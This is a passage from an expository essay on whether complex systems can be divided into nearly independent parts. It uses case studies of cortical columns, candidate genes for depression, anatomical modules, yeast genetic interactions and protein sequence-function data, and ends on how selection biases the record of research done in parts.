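Once neuroscientists agreed that the cortex has specialised areas, they could ask what those areas are made of. For several decades, the most popular answer was the cortical column.

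The cortex is a sheet about two millimetres thick, with six layers. In the mid-1950s the American physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that deals with touch, as *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes. When an electrode went straight down, nearly all the cells along its path responded to the same kind of stimulation, such as pressure on the skin, and to the same spot on the cat's body. When it went in at 45 degrees, the spot gradually shifted. Mountcastle concluded that the cells form vertical columns up to half a millimetre wide. The idea met so much scepticism that his co-workers asked him to leave their names off the paper.

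David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel soon found a similar pattern in vision. In 1958 they had spent hours recording from a cell in a cat's visual cortex that barely responded to anything. When they moved a glass slide in their equipment, the cell fired "like a machine gun". The slide's edge had cast a thin shadow on the cat's eye, and the cell responded to lines at that angle. Cells above and below it usually responded best to the same angle. Hubel and Wiesel also found that many cells respond more to one eye than to the other, and that cells favoring the same eye are grouped in bands. Their "ice-cube model" shows a small block of visual cortex with slabs for different angles crossing slabs for the two eyes, in a pattern that repeats across the whole area.

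In 1978 Mountcastle proposed that the entire cortex consists of columns that all perform the same computation on different inputs. If he had been right, anyone who understood one column would have understood the basic working of all of them. This hope influenced the Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005 and tried to simulate a mammal's brain in detail, starting with a small block of rat cortex. Schierwagen (2018) points out in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* that the project relied on the hypothesis that columns are the cortex's building blocks. A careful model of one block may still be worth having, but it can represent the rest of the cortex only if the blocks repeat.

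The electrode recordings were weaker evidence for separate columns than they seemed. If a thick plank's colour fades smoothly from red at one end to yellow at the other, a hole drilled straight down will pass through a single colour, and a hole drilled at a slant will pass through changing colours. Neither result shows that the plank is made of separate blocks. Hubel and Wiesel knew about this difficulty. In one long slanting recording, the preferred angle changed by about 10 degrees every 25 to 30 micrometres, which is close to the distance between neighbouring cells, so they couldn't tell whether the change was smooth or came in small steps. In 1974 they wrote that they must either broaden the definition of a column or decide that the system for angles was "not strictly columnar".

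The bands for the two eyes had better support. Hubel and Wiesel injected a radioactive tracer into one eye of a monkey, and it travelled to the cortex, where it formed stripes about 0.4 mm wide. This method used no electrode, so the angle of recording can't have produced the stripes.

Stripes in one area were not enough to support Mountcastle's general theory. To explain why nobody could see boundaries between columns under a microscope, he proposed that each column contains many "minicolumns", thin vertical bands of cells with stronger connections inside each band than between bands. This is close to Simon's definition of near-decomposability, and anatomists could check whether minicolumns fit it. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, cite measurements from a cat's visual cortex in which 90% of the synapses, the junctions between neurons, linked to cells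 more than 100 micrometres from the minicolumn. By this measure, minicolumns are not nearly decomposable.

In 2005, fifty years after Mountcastle's discovery, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams published a review called *The cortical column: a structure without a function*. Much of their evidence came from comparing animals. They considered the columns for angles and eyes, and also barrels, which are clusters of cells in the touch area that each respond mainly to one whisker.

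| Structure | Evidence that animals can manage without it |
|---|---|
| **Columns for angles** | Rats and squirrels have none, but many of their cells respond selectively to angles |
| **Columns for the two eyes** | Some primates have none but see about as well as those that do; about 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined had none |
| **Barrels** | Cats, raccoons and beavers have whiskers but no barrels |

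Guinea pigs have barrels but, unlike rats, don't sweep their whiskers back and forth to explore. Some squirrel monkeys have columns and others of the same species don't, so differences between species can't explain the variation. These comparisons show that animals can see and feel without columns, but not that columns do nothing in the animals that have them, since two brains may do the same job in different ways.

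If columns have no function, they may be "an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation", as Dale Purves and colleagues suggested. *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* contrasts this view with the belief that modules are useful to the brain. Hubel and Wiesel had noted that putting similar cells side by side saves wiring. So a column, like some of the clusters in Clune and colleagues' simulations, could be real without corresponding to any separate step in what the brain does.

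Neuroscientists still disagree about what to do with the idea of the cortical column. Haueis and Margulies would stop treating the column as the cortex's building block but keep the word for particular local structures, which are useful for tasks such as testing new scanning methods. Others want to replace the column with a "canonical microcircuit", a standard pattern of connections between types of neuron, with no fixed spatial boundaries. The best-known version comes from cat visual cortex, and researchers don't yet know whether it holds for all mammals. Horton and Adams would stop looking for a common unit and describe each area's circuits separately.

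The column also has defenders. *Columnar connectome* still describes the cortex as composed of modular units less than a millimetre across, citing mainly studies of vision in monkeys and other primates. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* lists modular patterns in animals as distantly related as cats and platypuses, most often in the areas that first receive sensory input. Experimenters can control the input to those areas by showing an animal a line or touching its paw, which is much harder to do for areas involved in planning or memory. So the areas where columns are easiest to find may not be typical of the cortex. *Emergence in the brain, Part I* makes a similar point about the whole field, arguing that researchers prefer to take on problems that look nearly decomposable.

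With the column, as with phrenology, researchers divided the brain in the wrong way. They took a real pattern from a few sensory areas and made it the unit of the whole cortex. They also paid too little attention to sideways connections, so they overlooked some interaction. But these mistakes don't make the cortex indivisible, and Horton and Adams's plan to describe it area by area is itself a decomposition. Schierwagen concludes that scientists must stop assuming they can understand complex cognitive systems by taking them apart. He also has a more general argument about how models relate to organisms, but the trouble with columns gives his conclusion little support. Flourens made a similar leap when he inferred from the failure of Gall's organs that the cerebrum has no parts.

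### Eighteen genes for depression

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's liability to major depression. Searching the whole genome for the genes responsible was too expensive in the 1990s, so researchers picked likely candidates. The favourite was *SLC6A4*, the gene for a protein that removes the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between neurons. Many antidepressants block this protein, and the gene has two common versions, one short and one long, that are easy to tell apart.

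Early studies linked the short version of the serotonin transporter gene to depression, but later ones often failed to find the link. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues offered a possible reason. In their data, stressful events were more strongly associated with depression in people who had the short version. If that was right, studies could disagree because their participants had been through different amounts of stress. By 2018 their paper had been cited more than 8,000 times.

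According to *Major Depressive Disorder*, a review of theories about the illness, researchers have published more than 1,500 studies of over 200 candidate genes, with conflicting results. Most of the studies were small. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller examined 103 psychiatric studies of interactions between candidate genes and the environment, published from 2000 to 2009, and found a median sample of 345 people. They also found that 96% of new results were statistically significant, compared with only 27% of attempts to repeat an earlier result. A gap that large suggests that many researchers who looked for a new effect and didn't find one never published their results.

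In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the candidates on a much larger scale. They chose the 18 genes that had each featured in at least ten studies of depression, and registered their plan before the analysis. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people. For 16 of the genes, they could identify one variant that most earlier studies had focused on. They tested whether these variants, alone or in combination with childhood abuse, traumatic events in adulthood or poverty, were associated with eight measures of depression.

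| | Tests, approximately | Significant results expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Variant alone** | 128 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Variant combined with environment** | 512 | 1.6 | 0 |

The single positive result was tiny, with each copy of one variant of the gene *COMT* associated with depression scores 1.7% lower. The famous variant of *SLC6A4* had no detectable effect, with or without stress. Border and colleagues also tested whole genes, in case earlier researchers had picked the right genes but the wrong variants. One gene, *DRD2*, was associated with depression in one large sample but not in the other. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

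Defenders of candidate genes had argued that huge studies measure depression and stress too crudely to detect the genes' effects. Border and colleagues tested this by simulating an effect just large enough for a study of 1,000 people to have a 50% chance of detecting it. A sample the size of theirs would almost certainly have detected the same effect, even if coin tosses had decided half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma. Their actual data were also good enough to show that childhood trauma raises the odds of depression by about 66%.

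A panel of the US National Institute of Mental Health has recommended that researchers abandon candidate-gene studies of psychiatric traits, but such studies still appear. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* reviews those testing whether exercise affects people differently depending on a particular gene. It describes many of the proposed interactions as biologically plausible but a large, repeatable one as statistically unlikely.

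Most of the errors about candidate genes were chance results, like the dead salmon's brain activity, so larger samples could correct them.

### Adding up small effects

Genome-wide association studies replaced candidate-gene studies. Researchers test millions of variants across the genome without deciding in advance which ones should matter, and use a very strict threshold to avoid chance results. In one such study of about 480,000 people, published in 2018, the strongest variant raised the odds of depression by just 4.4%. A study testing only that variant would need about 34,000 people to have a good chance of detecting its effect, roughly 100 times the median sample in the studies Duncan and Keller reviewed.

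*Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations implicating cell types* (2025) compared 688,808 people who had had major depression with 4.4 million who had not. The associations it found lie at 635 places in the genome. Researchers can combine such results into a polygenic score:

score = Σᵢ βᵢ*x*ᵢ.

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of copies of variant *i* that a person has (0, 1 or 2), and βᵢ is the estimated effect of each copy.

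The formula shows why failed localization differs from failed decomposition. Suppose 1,000 variants each account for 0.04% of the variation in some trait. Nobody could reasonably call any of them the gene for the trait, and leaving one out would make no noticeable difference. Together they account for 40% of the variation, so the score predicts the trait fairly well. Localization to a few genes has failed completely, but the score is an extreme case of decomposition because it treats each variant's effect as independent of the others and adds the effects up.

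| | Effects add up | Effects depend on one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Few parts** | One gene causes Huntington's disease | Two wires, either of which can light a lamp |
| **Many parts** | Thousands of variants influence height | A hash function scrambles every bit of a message |

Localization gets harder from the top row to the bottom, and decomposition from left to right. Height closely resembles the invented example. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues identified about 12,000 variants that together account for around 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry.

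Scores for depression are much less accurate. In *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations implicating cell types*, the scores explain at most 5.8% of the variation in liability among Europeans. Some of the shortfall comes from the way researchers define depression. *Genetics of Major Depressive Disorder in a Homogeneous Population with Uniform Phenotyping* applied the same diagnostic criteria to 64,941 Dutch participants and estimated that common variants account for 13.4% of the variation in liability, compared with 8.4% in large studies that mix different definitions. That is still well below the 37% estimated from twin studies. Rare variants or interactions between genes might make up the difference, or the twin estimate might be too high.

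Even an accurate score wouldn't show that the genes act separately in the body. Suppose a trait appears only in people who have both of two variants, and half the population has each one, independently of the other. For each variant, half the people who have it show the trait and nobody without it does, so each appears to have its own effect even though neither does anything alone. A score that adds the two effects accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the trait. Such a score can decompose the differences between people even if the mechanism that produces the trait is far less divisible. Researchers have to measure epistasis, the interaction between genes, directly to find out how much there is.

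For depression, researchers looked for the right kind of part but expected far too few of them. They therefore divided the problem wrongly, at least for the share of the variation that scores can predict. The rest might still involve strong interactions. A coarser division may also be useful, because the variants in the 2025 study tend to affect genes active in particular types of neuron. These variants are also found more often than expected near the targets of antidepressants, so looking for candidates there made some sense.

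### Parts whose jobs change

Some philosophers think neuroscience has produced real failures of decomposition as well as failed localizations. A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, what each part does and how they are organised. Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that localization and decomposition define this kind of explanation, and that systems neuroscience contains good explanations that violate both. They conclude that philosophers must either broaden the idea of a mechanism or accept that some biological explanations aren't mechanistic.

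Silberstein and Chemero think that properties of a whole network, and the way its activity changes over time, may explain mental abilities and disorders such as schizophrenia. One network property is the average number of links on the shortest route between two points. In a ring of 1,000 points, each linked to its ten nearest neighbours, the average is about 50. If someone redirects a small share of the links to points chosen at random, the average drops to a fraction of that, though most neighbourhoods look much as they did before. Signals can then cross the network quickly, and no single point is responsible for the change.

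In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston agrees that brains are complex in these ways but denies that this rules out decomposition. In his view, critics like Silberstein and Chemero have refuted only atomism, the idea that each part has a function one can specify while largely ignoring the rest of the system. He defends a weaker idea called contextualism, on which a part's function may change with the situation, as long as one can say what the part does in a given situation and different parts change in different ways.

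Burnston's main example is a visual area called MT, which textbooks usually call the motion area. About 94% of its cells also respond to depth. Their activity predicts how far away an animal judges an object to be, and stimulating the area electrically can change that judgement. Nobody can divide MT into a motion half and a depth half, because the same cells respond to both. But MT still differs from its neighbours, which respond to other features in other situations. Such areas seem to be common. Burnston cites a review of brain-scanning studies in which the average area of the cortex was involved in nine different types of task. So even Broca's area may be a real part of the brain without being the kind of speech organ Gall imagined.

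If one group of cells has several functions, something has to select the right one. Burnston thinks that the brain's electrical rhythms may do this, through a process called multiplexing. Suppose some cells fire at the same rate whether an animal sees something light or something dark. Another brain area couldn't distinguish the two from the firing rate alone. But if the cells fire at the peaks of a background rhythm for dark and at the troughs for light, an area synchronized with that rhythm can respond to just one of them.

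Bechtel doubts that brain regions are as independent as Simon's model requires, because the visual system has as many connections running back towards its early stages as running forward, and even more running sideways. But he thinks the regions are still specialised. In his account, most connections are local and let neighbouring cells work together on one task, while a smaller number of long ones allow distant activity to change what those cells do.

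Critics understandably find such replies too accommodating. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, a follow-up to the 2013 paper, argues that if mechanistic explanation no longer needs localization and decomposition, the term may cover almost anything. An example shows when this worry is justified. If a brain had 30 parts and each did something different in each of three situations, a scientist would need 90 descriptions. If what each part did depended on which of the other 29 were active, each part would face 2²⁹ situations, and the scientist would need about 16 billion descriptions. One could still list the parts and say what each was doing at any moment, but dividing the brain into them would no longer make it easier to understand. Simon's point about the limits of memory and computation would apply in full.

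So contextualism is most convincing where a few broad contexts cover most of what a part does. MT is a good example, since it responds to depth whether or not anything is moving. For most brain areas, nobody knows how many contexts there are. Burnston accepts that researchers will have to keep adding functions as they test new situations, and that his argument doesn't show that every system is decomposable.

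The histories of phrenology, the cortical column and candidate genes support Silberstein and Chemero less than one might expect, because in each case localization failed but some form of decomposition survived. The visual area MT is a harder case. Burnston counts it as a genuine part because its responses differ from those of other areas, but he doesn't apply Simon's requirement that interactions between parts be weak. Two neuroscientists counting decomposable systems could therefore agree about every recording from MT and still disagree about whether to include it.

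## Surveys and measurements of modules and interactions

Case histories show that researchers sometimes divide a system wrongly, but not how often, because historians choose which cases to tell. Finding out how common decomposable systems are requires counting them or measuring how strongly their parts interact. The choice of what to count can still distort the answer.

### Skulls, jaws and flowers

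Anatomists define a module much as Simon defined a subsystem, as a group of body parts more closely tied to one another than to other parts. *In search of morphological modules* (Esteve-Altava, 2016) reviewed 205 research articles from 1958 to 2015 that looked for modules in animals or plants. Most such studies measure many specimens and check which parts vary together. If animals with a long upper jaw also tend to have a long lower jaw, but not a wide braincase, the two jaws may form a module.

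Researchers found modules in 73% of the articles. In the other 27%, they found that the whole was more integrated than modular. They confirmed at least one of their own hypotheses in only 42%, so in at least 31% they reported modules without confirming any. This may be a good sign that they trusted the measurements over their expectations. But researchers who will accept any grouping have many chances to find one, since even random networks can have high modularity scores.

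A module in this sense doesn't have to be nearly decomposable. Suppose measurements inside a group have an average correlation of 0.6 with one another and 0.5 with measurements elsewhere. With enough specimens, an anatomist could call the group a module, though the links across its boundary are almost as strong as those inside it. Researchers also draw the boundaries in different places. Some divide the mammal skull into a face and a braincase, while others divide it into three or six modules, and the lower jaw has been divided into two or five. One would expect this disagreement if interactions have no clear gaps in strength, because the choice of epsilon then determines the parts.

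Esteve-Altava found the articles by searching titles for eleven terms, including "modularity" and "modular evolution" but also "morphological integration" and "phenotypic integration", so the search didn't obviously favour one result. It would still miss an anatomist who looked for modules, found none and wrote about something else. The odds of modularity in the record are 73 to 27, or 2.7. By the odds rule, the true split would be even if studies that found modules were 2.7 times as likely to get onto the list as studies that didn't, and a filter that mild is easy to imagine.

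Mammals made up 61% of the articles, with humans alone at 19% and mice at 11%. Plants and arthropods, the group that includes insects, had about a tenth each, and sponges and corals had almost none. This selection differs somewhat from the one Simon had in mind, because curiosity seems to have drawn researchers to some of the difficult cases. The segmented body of an insect looks like an easy case for modularity, and biologists often call corals modular organisms, but the most popular subject was the vertebrate head, where modules are probably harder to mark off because so many processes overlap. Esteve-Altava suggests that researchers study heads because heads fascinate them, and perhaps because funding is available.

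Modules may also have looked more distinct than they are because only 13% of the articles on vertebrates examined soft tissue. A muscle can pull on several bones at once, so a skull measured without its muscles might look more divided than a living head is.

The review found no statistical link between an article's result and its method. If one method imposed modules that weren't there, articles using it should have reported modules more often. The lack of a link is some evidence against this, but most studies of animals measured size and shape in one of two related ways, and comparing them would not reveal a bias they shared. Also, only about 55 articles reported no modules, too few to reveal modest differences between methods. Esteve-Altava concludes that biologists know too little about most body plans to assume that modularity is widespread in all of them.

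### Yeast, time and heat

Anatomists have to work with the variation that nature provides. Engineers can often set each factor themselves and test every combination, which they call a factorial experiment. Suppose a baker varies the amount of yeast, the rising time and the oven temperature, and gets loaves of these heights in centimetres:

| | Cool oven, short rise | Cool oven, long rise | Hot oven, short rise | Hot oven, long rise |
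|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary yeast** | 8 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| **Extra yeast** | 11 | 17 | 12 | 14 |

The main effect of a factor is the average change it makes. Extra yeast adds 3, 7, 3 and 3 cm in the four columns, so its main effect is 4 cm. In a two-factor interaction, the effect of one factor depends on the other. Averaged over the two ovens, extra yeast adds 3 cm after a short rise and 5 cm after a long one. There is also a three-factor interaction, because a long rise makes the extra yeast more effective only in the cool oven.

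The hot oven adds 1 cm in three of the four comparisons and takes away 3 cm in the fourth, so its main effect is zero. A baker who looked only at main effects would conclude that the oven temperature doesn't matter.

An experiment with ten factors, each with two settings, has ten main effects, 45 two-factor interactions and 120 three-factor interactions, and testing every combination takes 1,024 trials. Experimenters often run only a fraction of these trials, assuming that interactions among many factors are negligible. Whether that is reasonable depends on how large such interactions usually are. Li (2006), in *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, an MIT doctoral thesis, analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments to measure regularities among main effects and interactions.

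Published factorial experiments are a selected group, and collecting more of them doesn't change that. A baker can change the yeast without changing the oven, but nobody runs a factorial experiment on inflation and unemployment because a government can't set them separately. Experimenters also tend to choose settings at which the process still works. Any regularity in such data therefore describes systems that already have separate controls, used within a range where the systems behave reasonably well.

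### A trait that needs two variants

The oven's main effect of zero shows that an average can hide an interaction. Averaging can also make an interaction look like the separate effects of single factors.

Geneticists measure how much people differ in a trait by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They usually calculate how much of the variance the summed effects of single genes can explain, and attribute only the remainder to interactions between genes. The additive part is often large, which many have taken to mean that interactions are unimportant. Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, argue that this doesn't follow, because fitting the additive part first can credit it with variance that interactions produce.

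The table compares the earlier example of a trait that appears only in people with both of two variants with a trait to which each variant adds one unit. All four combinations of variants are equally common.

| Variants | Trait that needs both | Best additive prediction | Trait that adds up | Best prediction from "both or not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.67 |
| **First only** | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.67 |
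| **Second only** | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.67 |
| **Both** | 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 2 |
| **Share of variance explained** | | 67% | | 67% |

For the trait that needs both variants, the best additive prediction starts at −0.25 and adds 0.5 for each variant. It is wrong by 0.25 every time, which leaves one-third of the variance unexplained (0.0625 of 0.1875).

The last two columns reverse the procedure. The analyst first groups people only by whether they have both variants, and predicts the average for each group. This explains two-thirds of the variance of a trait whose genes don't interact. An analyst who fitted interactions first would conclude that the additive effects were unimportant.

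The additive share also depends on how common the variants are, even when the genes work in the same way. If each variant has a frequency of *p*, the additive share for the trait that needs both is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). That is 18% when *p* is 10%, 67% when it is 50% and 95% when it is 90%.

Huang and Mackay tried the reversal on a larger scale. They simulated 5,000 individuals with 1,000 varying sites in their DNA and analysed each data set under three assumptions: that effects added up, that one version of each gene dominated the other, or that sites acted in pairs. Each analysis nearly always captured more than 40% of the genetic variance, even when its assumption was false. They then analysed the real heights of 5,497 people of European ancestry. The two non-additive analyses gave higher estimates than the additive one, although Huang and Mackay had paired the sites at random.

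They argue that a high additive share of the variance is poor evidence either for or against the view that height depends on interactions. Breeders can still use the additive share to predict how closely offspring will resemble their parents.

### Nine thousand strains of yeast

Some of the conclusions that Huang and Mackay criticise came from yeast, which geneticists can cross in large numbers and grow under controlled conditions. One was in a 2013 paper, where Joshua Bloom and others inferred little interaction from a large additive share. Bloom et al. (2015) compared additive effects with interactions in a cross of 4,390 strains and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*.

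Cromie, Lo and colleagues (2026) used more varied yeast in *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*. They crossed eight strains from sources such as palm wine, soil and tree bark, and measured how well 9,344 of the descendants grew in ten conditions. Genetic differences accounted for 95–99% of the variation in growth. Additive effects accounted for 76% on a medium containing the toxic metal cadmium, but only 38% on an ordinary rich medium.

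Huang and Mackay's objection is much weaker against the second of these figures. An additive analysis can count interaction effects as effects of single genes, so a large additive share doesn't show that genes act separately. But if additive effects explain less than half of the genetic variation even with some interactions counted this way, the genes probably interact a good deal. The main alternative is that the analysis missed some effects of single genes, for example because its genetic markers didn't track them well.

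Cromie and colleagues also looked for interactions directly by testing pairs of markers across the genome, about 15 million pairs in each condition. They recorded the strongest interaction between each pair of chromosomes, and 687 of these 1,200 maxima (57%) were statistically significant. Each maximum is the strongest of many thousands of results, so 57% is not the share of gene pairs that interact. Most of the interactions were weak, and the median explained 1.5% of the variance. Only cadmium and galactose, a sugar, had any above 5%, and the strongest reached 16.5%.

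Simon's idea of near-decomposability predicts roughly this pattern of common but weak interactions. But the experiment couldn't reliably detect interactions below about 1.4% of the variance. The median is close to that limit, and there may be many more interactions below it. Allowing the genes in the additive models to interact in pairs hardly improved predictions, so most of the missing variation is still unexplained. Some of it could come from interactions among three or more genes. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which form 18 million pairs and 36 billion triples, so testing every triple is far harder than testing every pair.

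A problem can sometimes be divided usefully despite a strong interaction, as with growth on galactose. One gene, *GAL3*, which helps switch on the machinery for digesting galactose, explained 42% of the variation in growth. A geneticist can group the strains by their versions of a few genes and then study each group separately, since different genes affected growth in each. Burnston would similarly describe a brain area in each of a few contexts.

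People can easily miscount causes, as the same gene shows. Two of the eight founding strains had versions of *GAL3* that made their descendants grow poorly on galactose. One change in the DNA next to the gene appeared only in these two strains, so it looked like the cause. When Cromie and colleagues reversed that change, it had no effect. Each strain had its own damaging mutation inside the gene, so there were two causes. At least 36 of the 349 regions they linked to growth must also contain more than one causal variant, because the regions' effects were too varied for a single variant to produce.

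### Thousands of versions of one protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. Researchers can now make thousands of versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. Allowing any amino acid at each of four positions, for example, gives 160,000 versions. An analyst can give all the versions equal weight, so the result won't depend on which ones are common in nature. This removes one of Huang and Mackay's difficulties.

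Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reanalysed 20 data sets of this kind, from antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and others. They calculated how far versions of a protein with a particular amino acid differ from the average of all versions, then added the extra effects of pairs and triples. They tested each model by predicting versions they had left out when fitting it.

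| Effects in the model | Median share of variance predicted | Without correction for limits on the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| **Single amino acids** | 91% | 59% |
| **Singles and pairs** | 96% | 87% |
| **Singles, pairs and triples** | 98% | 95% |

With the correction, the effects of single amino acids and pairs predicted at least 92% of the variance in every data set. In each set, at most 2% of the versions differed from the prediction by more than a fifth of the measured range. In all but one set, 6 to 44 effects were enough to predict 90% of the variance.

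A jellyfish fluorescent protein comes close to the kind of system Simon described. Park and colleagues analysed versions that differed at 13 positions. The strong interactions were concentrated among five positions packed tightly around the part that emits light. These five accounted for 86% of the variance, and nine of the ten possible pairs among them interacted.

Other work on proteins supports the same conclusion. In *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024) sampled from sets of more than ten billion possible protein versions and found that the rules for at least some proteins are remarkably simple. *One billion year old rules of protein stability revealed* (2025) reports a study of SH3 domains, a family of small protein units. The study's first author, Albert Escobedo, describes protein stability as "more like Lego than Jenga", because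 changing one piece rarely threatens to bring down the whole structure.

Even when every version is measured, an additive model can account for variation that comes from interactions. In the two-variant example, the four combinations were equally common, and the additive share was still two-thirds. But that share falls quickly as more parts depend on one another, as in a protein that has two possible amino acids at each position and works only if several positions all have the right one.

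| Positions that must all be right | Variance explained by singles | By singles and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 67% | 100% |
| **3** | 43% | 86% |
| **4** | 27% | 67% |
| **10** | 1% | 5% |

Park and colleagues' uncorrected medians of 59% and 87% are still far from the bottom row. If most of the proteins had depended on ten positions in this all-or-nothing way, the medians would have been much lower. So the protein work answers part of the objection, at least for the tested positions. The corrected figures are harder to interpret.

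### Weak binding or none

The correction deals with a real problem. Most tests of a protein have a lower limit, below which it seems not to work at all, and an upper limit, above which it can't seem to work any better. Park and colleagues assumed that amino acids contribute to a hidden score, *s*, and that the measured result is

*y* = *L* + (*U* − *L*)/(1 + e⁻ˢ),

where *L* is the lower limit and *U* the upper one. Take limits of 0% and 100%, a protein with a score of −6 and three mutations that each add 3. The measured activity goes from 0.2% to 5%, then to 50% and then to 95%. The first mutation seems to do very little and the next two a great deal, although all three contribute equally to the score. Without the correction, an analyst would report interactions that exist only on the scale of measurement.

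The same formula can also hide a real interaction. If the score starts at −95 and each of ten mutations adds 10, nine mutations give a score of −5 and activity below 1%, while all ten give a score of 5 and activity above 99%. An additive score therefore fits an all-or-nothing dependence on ten mutations almost perfectly.

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), who had helped produce several of the data sets, raised an objection of this kind in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, a reply to an early draft of Park and colleagues' paper. Many of the measurements were already on an energy scale, where Dupic and colleagues would expect effects to add up without correction. They think correcting such data can hide real interactions.

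The two groups disagree most clearly about an antibody tested against one strain of influenza. Of its 65,536 versions, 99.9% showed no detectable binding. Single amino acids explained 1% of the variance without the correction and 97% with it. Park and colleagues think that the amino acids contribute separately to binding, but that the test can't detect binding until it is fairly strong. Dupic and colleagues think that several mutations have to be present together before the antibody binds at all. Measuring more versions with the same test wouldn't settle this. A more sensitive test might, although Dupic and colleagues argue that any binding too weak for the current test to detect would not be specific to the virus.

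They also object to measuring importance by the share of variance. For one antibody, they found interactions among five mutations about 100 times as large as the measurement error, though such interactions added little to the variance explained. These could still matter for evolution, which usually proceeds one mutation at a time from a particular protein. Dupic and colleagues give an example with the same four numbers as the trait that needs two variants. Each mutation has an effect of its own when measured from the average of all four combinations, but no effect when measured from the protein with neither mutation, in which case the whole change is an interaction. If evolution starts from that protein, natural selection does not favour either mutation until the other is present.

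Both descriptions fit the data perfectly. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* shows more generally that one model can have many sets of coefficients, depending on the convention, and that different conventions suit different regions of the possible sequences. So two researchers can agree on every measurement of a protein, yet one can call it simple and the other complex.

### Simple on average, hard to divide

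The difference between the two descriptions affects how work can be divided. The obvious way to split the study of a protein is to start with its natural form, give each person one mutation to test, and add up the results. Park and colleagues tried a version of this, calculating the effects of single mutations, pairs and triples from a particular starting protein. At each stage, they could predict a median of less than 20% of the variance among versions with more mutations.

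This method works badly partly because it adds and subtracts individual measurements, so their errors accumulate. Dupic and colleagues agree that it performs poorly, and point out that most of the original studies instead fitted all the measurements together. Fitting them together is effective, but it estimates each mutation's effect using results from many versions of the protein. The effects can therefore be simple even if separate workers, each studying one mutation, could not discover them.

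Finding the important effects can also take a lot of data. Apart from three very small sets, Park and colleagues needed a median of 5% of all versions, chosen at random, to predict 90% of the variance. In the influenza example, ten single effects explained that much, but finding them took about 16,000 of the 65,536 versions because nearly all the versions showed no binding. Another antibody had as many versions, but nearly all were within the range of the test, and 99 were enough. Park and colleagues suggest testing single and double mutations in a varied set of working proteins instead of sampling at random.

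### What complete measurement leaves out

A bacterial regulatory sequence looks less simple than the proteins. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* analyses an experiment on nearly all 262,144 versions of a nine-letter stretch just before the start of a gene, where the cell's protein-making machinery attaches. The experiment measured how much protein resulted. On the scale of the analysis, a mutation typically changed the result by 0.26, and changing one other letter typically changed that effect by 0.21, so the interactions were almost as large as the effects. Measurement errors may have inflated the second figure, but the method filled in the missing versions by assuming as little interaction as possible, which may have lowered it.

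Measuring every combination within such a system largely avoids the bias toward cases people notice, because researchers record the dull, broken and nonsensical versions along with the interesting ones. A literature survey is more exposed to this bias, since a failed search for modules may never be published.

But researchers still have to choose the system, and they can measure it completely only if they limit it to a few positions and one function. Sixteen positions with two possible amino acids each have 65,536 combinations, and forty have more than a trillion. Researchers hold the rest of the protein constant, which is the kind of controlled environment that Wimsatt warned about. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this probably kept the protein's overall shape the same in most versions. A mutation that changed the shape could alter many interactions at once, and proteins whose distant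 parts regulate one another may also be more complicated.

Not all the choices favoured simplicity. In most of the data sets, researchers had picked positions that they knew were important or that vary between related proteins. Park and colleagues deliberately included three small sets in which others had reported complex interactions, and in another set the original researchers had chosen positions that were likely to interact. Park and colleagues also required repeated measurements to agree closely and at least 40% of the possible versions to be present. These standards are sensible, but they limit the sample to proteins that work well in this kind of experiment.

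Park and colleagues would like to compare their simple proteins with some that have more interactions among three or more amino acids, but they write that nobody has found any yet. Such proteins may be rare, or researchers may have been studying the wrong proteins, positions or functions. Choosing proteins and positions at random, before anyone knows how they behave, would test this better than adding more data sets of the present kind.

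## What the record of research done in parts leaves out

Measuring how strongly the parts of a protein interact doesn't show how often research tasks can be divided. Someone deciding whether to split a problem among ten workers will usually look at projects that others completed in parts. There are many of these, including some impressive recent ones by AI agents. But a project enters this record only if somebody chose it, divided it, succeeded and announced the result, and problems can drop out at each stage.

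### Puzzles that should have solutions

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described the first of these filters in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, published in 1962, the same year as Simon's paper. Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on puzzles. A field's shared theories and methods, which he called its paradigm, help its members choose problems that should have solutions. They tend to dismiss other problems as metaphysical, as another field's business or as not worth the trouble. Kuhn's example of a bad puzzle is a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes. The pieces might conceivably fit together, but failing to assemble them wouldn't reflect on anyone's skill. He thought this habit of choosing soluble problems was one reason science seems to progress so fast.

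The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble", a phrase that became the title of his 1967 book of essays. In his view, good scientists work on the most important problems they think they can solve. He meant this partly as advice, and it is good advice for a scientist with only one career.

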